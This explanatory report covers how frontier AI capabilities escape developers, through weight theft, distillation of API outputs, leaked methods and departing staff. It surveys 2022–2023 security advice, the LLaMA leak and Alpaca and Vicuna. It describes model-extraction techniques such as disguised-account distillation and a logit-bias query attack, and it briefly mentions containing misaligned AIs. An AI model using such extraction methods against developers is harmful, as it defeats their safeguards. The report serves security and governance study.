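# Protecting AI model weights and the spread of capabilities by distillation, 2022–2026

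## How an AI capability can leave the company that built it

A capability is something an AI model can do, such as write software, solve mathematical problems or find security flaws. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, and the best known are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Since 2022, AI safety writers, governments and the developers themselves have looked for ways to keep the most advanced capabilities away from rivals, criminals and hostile states. Part of the motive is commercial, because these models are expensive to build and a competitor who gets one cheaply can undercut the company that paid for it. The rest is security, because attackers can use the same models that help defenders find software flaws.

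Much of the advice from 2022 and 2023 dealt with theft of the file that holds the trained model. A capability can also leave a company in other ways, and comparing them requires some specific terms.

### How developers build a model and sell access to it

Today's leading models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple units joined by connections. The model's weights are numbers that represent the strength of each connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The weights stay fixed once training ends, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model if they also have suitable chips and the architecture, which is the plan of how the units connect. Engineers also use the term "parameters", which is slightly broader and includes a few other learned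 numbers.

Training happens in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the public internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images for a model that will assist doctors. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems itself instead of learning from worked examples. A person or a computer program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. RL suits mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers.

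A reasoning trace, which many papers call a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working through a problem, before its final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle about something dark in the morning light, which lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately proposed a sugar cube, while one that wrote a trace considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. For anyone training their own model, the second response is more useful than its final answer alone because it also contains the steps.

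Most customers use a model through an API (application programming interface). They send a request, computers under the developer's control run the model, and they receive only the output, not the weights. An open-weight model's weights can be downloaded by anyone. After release, the developer cannot recall them, and users can run the model where nobody monitors them and remove its safeguards more easily.

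Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. By learning to imitate those outputs, the student can acquire some of the teacher's ability without anyone copying the teacher's weights.

Developers routinely distil their own models. Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board. Distillation traditionally often meant training on the probabilities a teacher model gave to every possible output, according to *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. The term now also covers training on ordinary written answers, and even using a strong model to grade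 a weaker one.

Adversarial distillation means distilling another company's model in violation of that company's terms, usually through disguised access. Some writers define it more narrowly. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reserves the term for distillation that benefits a foreign adversary of the United States.

### Four routes out

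Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study for the research group Rethink Priorities, lists open publication, replication, theft and leaked information among the ways that AI spreads from one organisation to another. The table instead sorts the possibilities by what the receiver obtains.

| Route | What the receiver gets | What it must still supply | Security measure that bears on it |
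|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | The complete model | Chips to run it, the architecture, some engineers | Guarding the file: few people with access, interfaces that resist copying, checks on insiders |
| Training on the model's outputs | Examples of the model's work, on subjects the receiver chooses | A base model, computing power for training, well-chosen prompts, skill | Monitoring API use, verifying customers, hiding reasoning traces |
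| Published or leaked training methods | Knowledge of what works | Computing power, data, a base model or the means to train one, skill | Restraint in publishing; compartmentalisation |
| Staff who change employers | Methods, plus the skill to apply them | Computing power, data, a base model or the means to train one | Compartmentalisation, which limits what each person knows |

Stealing a model's weights transfers more than any other route. According to Toner, the thief no longer needs a world-class team, months of research, or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training costs. RAND, an American research organisation, identified only two remaining requirements in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024): computing power to run the model, which it put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments, equal to about 750 words), and the architecture, which a thief might infer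 from the structure of the weights. The thief can then modify the model and use it without restriction or monitoring. The thief may be a foreign hacker or an employee who copies the file to a personal drive. The file does not contain the training method, though, so a thief who wants next year's model has to steal again or learn to build one.

Someone who trains on a model's outputs can get them through an ordinary account. Toner told the senators that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of building its own model, but cannot take a model wholesale. According to CNAS, a stronger model can help in those phases by writing new training examples, supplying reasoning traces, removing duplicates and errors from a dataset, and grading the student model's attempts during RL. Many American developers now hide reasoning traces from customers to prevent this use. Grading simple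 addition takes little ability, but a grader must be much more capable to judge whether a program still works in every detail after being moved to another programming language.

Distillation needs an existing teacher model, so it cannot directly advance the state of the art, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. It can, however, help a lagging developer catch up.

Distillation does not require access to the weights, so CNAS stresses that the money developers have spent on guarding them does not stop it. Controlling the API can help limit distillation, but Toner warns that many of the steps a company might take against distillers would also flag legitimate customers and get in the way of normal business.

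Lawyers and policy writers disagree about whether adversarial distillation should be called "theft". Sokhansanj argues that it should not, because the model remains a black box to the distiller and its ordinary outputs, which anyone with an account can get, are hard to defend as trade secrets. He sees the clearest lawbreaking in unlawful ways around a company's safeguards, such as using false accounts to get past a ban. Toner is more open to the charge. She says distillation could potentially count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means where it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data. The dispute matters for enforcement, but either way, a company can suffer adversarial distillation even if its weights never leave its control.

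Training methods are harder to guard because they are not contained in a single file. A method may be an algorithm, a data recipe or the right value for a setting, and Toner observes that such a secret can often be written in a few sentences, perhaps only one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND study, finds these insights scattered across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories. Someone can learn some of them from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Rivals may also reach the same idea independently.

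The main defence in that study is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge their work requires. At the lower levels of protection, this mostly extends what well-run companies already do. Against the most capable states, it could mean isolated facilities and limits on travel, remote work and communication, which would be a heavy burden on people whose work depends on comparing results.

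A researcher who changes employers takes methods along without copying anything. Toner says that such secrets frequently move between companies, and between countries, in researchers' heads. The new employer also gains someone who remembers which experiments failed and can recognise when a training run is going wrong, which a leaked document rarely provides. Compartmentalisation helps only to the extent that it limited what the researcher knew, and securing the weights does not help.

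These routes can also combine. Distillation requires a base model, which can be an open-weight model. A new recruit may know which outputs are worth collecting. CNAS argues that once one developer has gained a capability through distillation, others in the same country can distil it from that developer's model, so a single leak may reach companies that never had an account with the original developer.

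### Why the weights drew attention first

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. At two bytes each, it takes up two terabytes and still fits. Copying the one-terabyte version over a gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over two hours. Toner says the files of the leading models are probably several terabytes, and calls removing one "non-trivial but possible".

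Producing such a file is expensive. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million. Epoch AI multiplied 246 million hours of chip time by a rental price of roughly two dollars an hour. The figure is rough because the number of hours is based largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI says are often vague. If the trillion-parameter model cost as much to train, that would be about half a million dollars for each gigabyte on the drive.

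Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

AI companies also spend less on final training runs than on other research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of models it released. Most of the rest went on experiments, generating training data and other research. The two Chinese companies they examined, MiniMax and Z.ai, used about 23 and 12 percent of their research computing for final runs, respectively.

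A thief who copies the weights avoids all of this spending, and a follower who learns which experiments worked avoids part of it, so training methods are valuable for the same reason as weights. Denain and Wu point out that such a follower could in principle reproduce a result for a fraction of the original cost, and that it might learn what works from publications, rumours, training on a leading model's outputs, or just the news that something is possible.

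RAND nevertheless concentrated on weights, both because they were valuable and because they seemed to be the part a company could defend. The file is large, so an unauthorised copy is easier to notice or block. Few tasks require anyone to read the whole file, and a company can build interfaces that run the model without releasing the weights. The architecture is harder to protect because it is small, many researchers and engineers need to know it, and it can leave "in the mind of an engineer". Much training data comes from public sources. RAND said that the other components and the misuse of legitimate APIs also mattered, but left them outside the scope of the study. The study's five security levels grade the protection of weights against attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states.

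Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that he probably spent almost half his time thinking about "protecting that one file", the one containing the model's weights. He said the company was putting more security resources into protecting it than into anything else.

How well such a policy works depends on its purpose. One common measure is the capability gap, which is how far a follower's best model trails the leader's, in months or in points on a benchmark index. A company that sells access to its model may be content to stay a year ahead. Someone who fears that a capability will help people build weapons may find a year's delay useful but far from sufficient. Both need to know whether guarding the weights was enough to contain the capability.

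## What safety writers, companies and governments recommended, 2022–2023

In early 2022, many AI developers, including research groups inside large companies, posted their trained models' weights on public sites such as GitHub, where anyone could download them. Theft only matters for weights that are kept private, so the advice from 2022 and 2023 starts with reasons to keep them private.

### Letting people use a model without giving them the file

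A trained model is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and share the file of weights, and they can run the same file on the right computer to write an essay or sort social media posts by political leaning. Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, argued in *Structured Access* (2022) that developers should let people use the tool without giving them enough information to rebuild or alter it. The developer would control who could use the model and for what purpose, and would stop users from escaping those rules by modifying the model or making their own version.

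Shevlane concluded that no partial release of a model gives people enough knowledge for its good uses and too little for its bad ones. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they feared its answers would be offensive. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it fully. OpenAI at first released only the smaller versions of its GPT-2 model, but those were worse at most tasks, including harmless ones. People who receive a model can also pass it on.

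An API avoids these problems because users never hold a copy of the model. The developer can make them log in, monitor what they do, block those who break the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API partly for commercial reasons and partly because it worried about uses such as mass-produced disinformation. OpenAI permitted uses such as keyword extraction, banned others such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case.

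One objection is that this leaves a few companies deciding who may use powerful technology. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also doubted that handing out the software would spread power evenly, since an employee gains little from surveillance software that mainly serves employers.

Shevlane foresaw distillation through the API, which he called "model stealing", and cited research on it from 2016. He gave it only a few lines, and his one specific remedy was a quota on each user's queries. A quota does much less against someone who opens many accounts, and a strict one would also hamper large business customers.

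Shevlane listed the same danger for models that users download, since anyone running a model on their own machine can collect as many outputs as they like, so none of this counts against choosing an API over open release. The API adds a risk only compared with keeping the model inside the company, which would bring in no money from customers.

### The threat from state hackers

Structured access fails if someone steals the model's weights from the developer's servers. Shevlane noted that developers would need strong cybersecurity to prevent this, but he left the details to others. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (May 2022), Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim argued that preventing such theft would be very hard. Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team and Heim worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, but both wrote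 in a personal capacity.

They were concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. They believed that careless development of AGI could cause human extinction. If reckless groups could get ahead by hacking careful ones, the careful groups' precautions would achieve little. Better security would make such hacking harder and would also ease the competitive pressure on everyone.

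They worried more about states than about ordinary criminals. They thought it quite likely that states would increasingly target AGI developers, for military advantage, for economic gain, or because a government feared that a rival would build AGI first. They also described the many ways an attacker could get in. The paper that introduced GPT-3 had 31 authors, each of whom would have had a laptop and needed some access to the models. The work ran on cloud systems, and the Linux kernel, just one component of these, contains over 20 million lines of code. People were generally the weakest part, because an attacker can trick a developer into giving up a password or persuade a help desk to reset one.

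Ladish and Heim supported this with past break-ins. Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013 and stole designs. In 2020, attackers manipulated a few Twitter employees and took over the accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates. A group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and early hints suggested the culprits were teenagers. These cases are good evidence that rich technology companies are less secure than they should be. However, none involved a trained AI model, and Ladish and Heim accepted that states might not target AGI developers if they did not yet see AGI as strategically important.

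They wanted developers to start with up-to-date devices and software, end-to-end encryption and strong multi-factor authentication, and called staff training and background checks essential. They also wanted suppliers and organisations doing strategic research to invest in security. Beyond that, they deliberately avoided naming specific controls, because they cared more about raising awareness of the threat and encouraging investment in secure infrastructure.

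They wrote about protecting AI systems, source code and intellectual property, which would cover a stolen training method as well as a stolen model. They did not single out weights or discuss rivals training on a model's outputs.

Readers raised two objections to the whole approach. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay agreed that guarding against states is extremely hard but doubted that it was very relevant, because little of the research that advances AI capabilities spreads through espionage. The commenter added that misaligned AIs, those with harmful aims of their own, obviously should not leak. Another, who had worked at two large technology companies, thought a company probably could not stop a state without another state's help. This commenter said truly secure infrastructure would need hardware and software designed in-house, and every change would need approval from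 more people than the number of spies the company expected to have on staff. All of that would take money and time, so careful developers would fall behind careless ones.

The second objection is the bigger problem for anyone who wants security in order to protect a lead. One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the essay conceded that nobody knew whether AGI development could be secured, but considered it a hypothesis worth testing because many plans for making AI safe depend on the answer.

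### Karnofsky on security, publication and staff

Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote several essays about how AI companies should behave if their models became dangerous. He disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic and owned shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

He imagined cautious and incautious developers racing to build the same technology. Ideally, the cautious ones would stay ahead, so that they had time to make their systems safe and help contain everyone else's. In 2022 he advised them to share selectively. They should spread safety techniques and evidence of danger widely, but might demonstrate what the best systems could do only to people they trusted. They should keep some things, including the weights, entirely to themselves. He thought information about the training process was also worth protecting from hackers. He expected some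 decisions about sharing to be hard, because knowledge that makes a system safer often also makes it easier to build.

In February 2023, Holden Karnofsky gave companies more specific advice in *What AI companies can do today to help*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He described the weights as potentially very dangerous on their own and hard to protect against a well-resourced state. He asked companies for more security than commercial incentives would justify. Because secure enough systems could take years to build, he wanted companies to hire people to experiment with unusual setups before the need arose. He also wanted them to decide in advance when extremely costly measures would become worthwhile.

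In the same post, Karnofsky wrote that companies should generally put out as few breakthrough papers and flashy demonstrations as possible, because these attracted money and competitors. He recommended a formal process for deciding whether to publish a research result. He also wanted companies to choose employees and investors carefully, so that they would be less likely to leak dangerous information and more likely to support unprofitable decisions. He did not discuss researchers who take a job with a competitor.

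In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, published in June 2023, he treated security as one of four kinds of useful work. The others were research on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as intended), safety standards with monitoring, and successful but careful AI companies. For each of those three, he could describe a success so large that it might make up for failure elsewhere, but he mostly could not do this for security. The exception, which he called somewhat far-fetched, was an environment secure enough to hold even misaligned AIs significantly more capable than people.

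Karnofsky still thought security was worth the effort, because a company could probably make it difficult and unreliable for a state to steal a powerful model. If each attempt took months, the delay might matter a great deal. He also doubted that stolen weights alone would give a thief the full benefit of a model, since the thief might also have to reproduce much of the scaffolding (software that lets the model use tools and carry out longer tasks), the development environment and the procedures for using the model. This qualified his 2022 description of the weights as roughly all that anyone needed for a working copy.

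Karnofsky did not discuss distillation in either of the 2023 pieces, though he gave a good deal of attention to publication and leaks as well as to weights.

### Why theft of the weights seemed most urgent

Nobody in this group set out the whole argument for protecting weights first. Put together from their separate pieces, it goes roughly like this:

1. Training a frontier model is expensive, and copying the finished file is cheap.
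2. Whoever gets the file has the model's full capability at once and can remove its safeguards.
3. Some of the people able to steal the file would be less careful with it than the developer.
4. A careful developer would use its lead to make AI safer.
5. Theft therefore destroys the time that the lead would have bought.

Training a model costs much more than copying its weights. Karnofsky noted in 2022 that the code used to train a model might be fairly simple and not worth much by itself, while the weights came from an expensive training run.

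The writers mostly assumed that a thief would get the model's full capability, though Karnofsky came to doubt it. Their claim about safeguards has better support, because Shevlane had explained that anyone who holds an openly released model can retrain it to restore an ability the developer left out, and a thief with the file could do the same.

Ladish and Heim argued at length that states would have the means and the motive to steal model weights. They mostly assumed that the thieves would be less careful with them. That assumption is reasonable for a criminal group or a government in a hurry, but a state might handle a dangerous model more cautiously than a company under pressure to sell it.

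Karnofsky suggested that a lead could be valuable because a company several months ahead could use its own AI systems for huge amounts of safety research. This would help only if the company spent those months that way, and he admitted that outsiders would struggle to tell which companies would. He also thought that AI companies could do almost unlimited harm.

Even if all of this is right, it shows only that theft would be very damaging. Putting theft first also requires believing that the lead would not disappear anyway by other means. A stolen file can wipe out a lead in a day, while papers, new employees and collected outputs reduce it gradually. That is a good reason to worry about theft if it is reasonably likely, but if theft is rare and the slower leaks never stop, those leaks could do more to close the gap. The LessWrong commenter who thought little research spread through espionage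 made much the same point. Neither Ladish and Heim nor Karnofsky estimated how often theft would happen or how quickly a lead would shrink without it.

### What experts supported in the GovAI survey

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what AGI developers should do. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 of them responded. About half worked at AI developers, and most of the others were in academia or civil society. Twenty of the statements were optional, so only 36 to 39 people responded to many of the statements about security.

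About 97 percent of survey respondents agreed that developers should protect themselves against espionage by states and industry, and the same share wanted a plan for responding to security incidents. Eighty-eight percent supported "military-grade security", the survey's term for security that would increase with the models' capabilities until it matched or exceeded that of intelligence agencies.

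Respondents also agreed with nearly everything else, and support averaged 85 percent across the statements. Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement. For example, they had not specified when developers should adopt each measure, so someone who wanted intelligence-agency security that year and someone who wanted it once AGI was close could both have agreed.

The order of the statements is therefore more informative than the percentages. Ranked by average agreement, reviewing research for possible harms before publication came 12th out of 50, with 98 percent support. Protection against espionage came 15th. A system for tracking all copies of the weights, the statement most directly about weights, came 35th, with 77 percent support. The experts do not seem to have regarded the weights as the only thing that mattered.

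People working at AI developers supported military-grade security slightly less than others did, averaging 1.28 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.73 in civil society. The groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant, but the developers' staff were the people who would have had to work under those restrictions.

The survey was also not a fully independent check on the earlier essays. Heim co-wrote it, and the respondents included Karnofsky, Shevlane, Jason Clinton, who ran security at Anthropic, and Jason Matheny of RAND. The respondents were leading specialists in a small field, many of whom had already read one another's work.

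None of the survey's 50 statements or the 50 further practices that respondents suggested concerned rivals training on a model's outputs. Some of the measures would still have helped against it, such as checking customers' identities before giving them powerful models, which had 87 percent support, and closely monitoring how people use the models, which had 98 percent.

### Commitments from companies and advice from governments

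In July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased model weights. They would limit access to people whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. The promise covered only unreleased weights, so Meta could sign it and still publish its models.

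In the same month, Anthropic published its own recommendations in "Frontier Model Security". It advised developers to adopt two-party control, under which nobody can access the most sensitive systems without a colleague's approval. It also recommended following established standards for secure software development, and closer cooperation between AI companies and government, like that already in place for critical infrastructure.

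Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set a security standard that would apply once tests showed that the company's models had certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic would then have to protect the weights well enough that attackers without state backing were unlikely to steal them and a state could do so only at significant expense. This was more modest than the intelligence-agency standard in the GovAI survey, but easier to hold a company to, because it specified the attackers and when it applied.

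The British government published "Emerging processes for frontier AI safety" in October 2023, shortly before hosting an international summit on AI safety. The document listed securing model weights and monitoring for misuse among the practices the government wanted developers to consider. In the same month, RAND published an interim report on weight security, which led to its five security levels.

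In about eighteen months, the advice shifted from protecting AI projects in general to protecting the file that contains a model's weights. This made the advice easier to turn into rules, since a company can count the people who have access to a file.

### The measures to check

The table lists the recommendations that were specific enough to compare with what developers later did. The percentages are the shares of respondents in the GovAI survey who somewhat or strongly agreed. The limit on queries is the only measure proposed specifically to stop people from training on a model's outputs.

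| Measure | Who recommended or promised it | Survey support |
|---|---|---|
| Give access to weights only to staff who need it, and store them in a secure environment | White House commitments | Not asked |
| Track every copy of the weights | Schuett and colleagues | 77% |
| Require two people for critical decisions or sensitive access | Anthropic; Schuett and colleagues | 84% |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | White House commitments | Not asked |
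| Check the backgrounds of key staff | Ladish and Heim; Schuett and colleagues | 82% |
| Use current software, end-to-end encryption and strong multi-factor authentication, and train staff in security | Ladish and Heim | Not asked |
| Follow recognised security standards, adapted to AI | Anthropic; Schuett and colleagues | 78% |
| Raise security with capability, eventually to the level of intelligence agencies | Schuett and colleagues | 88% |
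| Test unusual high-security setups before they become necessary | Cold Takes | Not asked |
| Prepare a plan for security incidents | Schuett and colleagues | 97% |
| Share information about threats and incidents with other developers | Schuett and colleagues | 92% |
| Review research for possible harms before publishing it | Schuett and colleagues; a similar process in Cold Takes | 98% |
| Choose employees and investors partly to reduce the risk of leaks | Cold Takes | Not asked |
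| Offer powerful models through an API instead of releasing them | Shevlane; Schuett and colleagues, as something to "strongly consider" | 76% |
| Check who customers are before giving them access | Shevlane; Schuett and colleagues | 87% |
| Monitor how customers use the model | Shevlane; Schuett and colleagues | 98% |
| Limit the number of queries each user can make | Shevlane | Not asked |

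## The LLaMA leak and the first cheap copies of ChatGPT, 2023

In February 2023, Meta tried a middle course between publishing a model's weights and keeping them behind an API. Its *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced four language models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, for noncommercial research. Academics, civil society groups, government bodies and industrial laboratories could apply for copies of the weights, which Meta granted case by case.

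The models were strong for their time. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, a model more than ten times larger, on most benchmarks. The 13-billion-parameter version could run on a single graphics processor (GPU). Training the largest version took 2,048 GPUs about three weeks.

On Friday 3 March, a week after Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the files to one another, so there is no central copy to remove. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that someone proposed adding it to Meta's GitHub page. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak. It said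 that some people had tried to get around the approval process, defended its policy of sharing models with researchers, and asked GitHub to take down a copy.

The leak does not seem to have involved a break-in at Meta. Every approved researcher could copy the file, so one careless or willing recipient was enough to leak it, as Shevlane had warned the year before. Most of the measures that safety writers and governments were recommending protect only the copies inside a company, not those it deliberately sends out. Because Meta had sent the weights to outside researchers, the leak is weak evidence about how easily a state could hack a developer.

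Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta in June that the leak was regrettable but predictable. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering an API or a restricted environment on its own computers. They also conceded that some research is easier with the full model than with a closed system. In July, Meta still released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, including most businesses.

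### How distillation works

The leaked files were base models, which often failed to follow instructions. Researchers soon fixed this cheaply by training LLaMA on answers from OpenAI's models, a form of distillation.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) described the technique years before ChatGPT, as a way to transfer what a large network had learned to one small enough to serve many users. It pointed out that the probabilities a network assigns to wrong answers contain information. A good image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. The large network's full list of probabilities includes this information, which the label "BMW" on a training photo lacks.

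A network first gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. If the teacher's scores are v₁, v₂ and so on, the probability of answer i is

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so the unlikely answers become large enough to learn from. The student turns its own scores zᵢ into probabilities qᵢ with the same formula and the same temperature. Training then reduces the soft-target loss,

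L = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ

which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Suppose both models have to complete "The capital of Tanzania is" and there are only three possible answers. Dodoma is correct, Dar es Salaam is the largest city and a former capital, and "carrot" is absurd. The scores here are invented.

| Answer | Teacher's score | Teacher's probability, T = 1 | Teacher's probability, T = 2 | Student's score | Student's probability, T = 2 |
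|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodoma | 6 | 0.980 | 0.844 | 4 | 0.665 |
| Dar es Salaam | 2 | 0.018 | 0.114 | 0 | 0.090 |
| carrot | 0 | 0.002 | 0.042 | 2 | 0.245 |

At a temperature of 2, the loss is

L = −(0.844 ln 0.665 + 0.114 ln 0.090 + 0.042 ln 0.245) ≈ 0.68

A student that matched the teacher exactly would have a loss of 0.52. To reduce the loss, training changes each of the student's scores in proportion to (pᵢ − qᵢ) / T, which is +0.089 for Dodoma, +0.012 for Dar es Salaam and −0.101 for "carrot".

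If the student is trained only on the correct word, at the normal temperature, the changes are +0.133 for Dodoma, −0.016 for Dar es Salaam and −0.117 for "carrot". The student's score for Dar es Salaam was already too low, and this training lowers it slightly further, whereas the soft targets raise it.

When the correct answers were known, Hinton and colleagues also trained on them with an ordinary loss, given a smaller weight. They multiplied the soft-target loss by T² because a higher temperature shrinks that loss's gradients by about that factor.

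In their test on images of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they adjusted a single number that had made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

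### Learning from text alone

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, found a simpler method for models that produce sentences. They trained a large translation model, had it translate every sentence in the training set, and trained a small model on those translations as if people had written them. They did not give the small model the large model's probabilities. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) describes this as ordinary distillation over whole sentences with the temperature close to zero. In the Tanzania example, a temperature near zero would leave only the word "Dodoma".

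Discarding so much information helped in this case. Kim and Rush scored English-to-German translations on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. When each model chose the most likely next word, the small model scored 14.7 after normal training, 15.4 after learning from its teacher's word-by-word probabilities, and 18.9 after learning from the teacher's translations. The teacher, with more than twice as many parameters, scored 17.7, or 19.5 with a slower search for the best sentence. Kim and Rush suggested that the small model did well because it only had to learn the teacher's most likely translation, instead of using its limited capacity on every possible one.

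This matters for API security because commercial APIs sell access to a model's text output, so anyone with an account could follow the Kim and Rush method using a commercial model as the teacher. Soft targets were mostly unavailable, because GPT-4 chose each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 and OpenAI's API revealed the probabilities of at most the five most likely.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed a way around that limit, using a setting that let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens. Pushing four new tokens into the top five with each query eventually revealed the full list of scores. With a vocabulary of 100,000, it takes 25,000 queries to learn the probabilities for one token of one answer, which is too many for this to be a practical way to collect training data.

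### Alpaca and Vicuna

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford applied the text-only method to LLaMA. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, then had OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a close relative of ChatGPT, write 52,000 more examples in the same style for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on these examples took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

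The Stanford team announced Alpaca on 13 March, ten days after the leak. Academics could apply to Meta for the weights, so the project probably did not depend on the leak, but many of the hobbyists who soon repeated the method at home relied on the leaked weights.

Alpaca's five student authors then compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003 on everyday tasks such as writing emails, without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The test was small, and Taori and colleagues acknowledged its limits. They also reported that Alpaca seemed to make up facts more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it wrongly gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

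OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models, which was one reason the Stanford group restricted Alpaca to academic research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, saw Alpaca's low cost as a threat to companies like OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*.

The copies were cheap because Meta had already paid to train the base model. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), from students and academics at several American universities and one in Abu Dhabi, put the training of the smallest LLaMA at 82,000 GPU-hours, while turning that model into Alpaca took 24 GPU-hours.

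LMSYS published its own copy, Vicuna, on 30 March. The group fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted on a website called ShareGPT. Training cost about $300. Because the group did not need to query ChatGPT, Shevlane's query quota would not have stopped it.

LMSYS used GPT-4 to score each model's answers to 80 questions, with a maximum of ten points per question. Vicuna's total was 638 and ChatGPT's was 693, hence the headline claim of "90%* ChatGPT quality". The asterisk led to a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". LMSYS also warned that Vicuna was not good at mathematics, and that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics or programming.

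### What the copies had learned

Alpaca and Vicuna sounded like ChatGPT, but the tests could not show whether they matched its knowledge. In May 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley investigated this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's outputs. Their main dataset was a broad mix of conversations from ShareGPT, answers from a research collection, and exchanges with ChatGPT bots on public chat servers.

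At first the copies looked excellent. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written each one. They rated about 70 percent of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4 gave similar results when used as a judge.

Then the researchers gave the models standard tests of knowledge and programming. Training on the broad mixture did not improve on plain LLaMA's score in any of them, and sometimes lowered it. A larger base model helped, but more data did not. The copies had become much more like ChatGPT in other ways. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also did so 13 percent of the time, and the copy with the most training did so 81 percent of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself matched the first in this respect only 83 percent of the time. GPT-4 classified 57 percent of LLaMA's answers as authoritative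 in tone, compared with 98 percent of the copy's. The crowd workers, who were not experts, were apparently rewarding confidence and neat structure.

Gudibande and colleagues thought this happened because a model gains its knowledge mostly in pre-training. LLaMA had been pre-trained on a trillion tokens or more, and fine-tuning it on a tiny fraction of that mostly taught it how to present what it already knew. They thought that matching ChatGPT broadly with such weak base models would require a vast and varied dataset, closer in size to the one used for pre-training.

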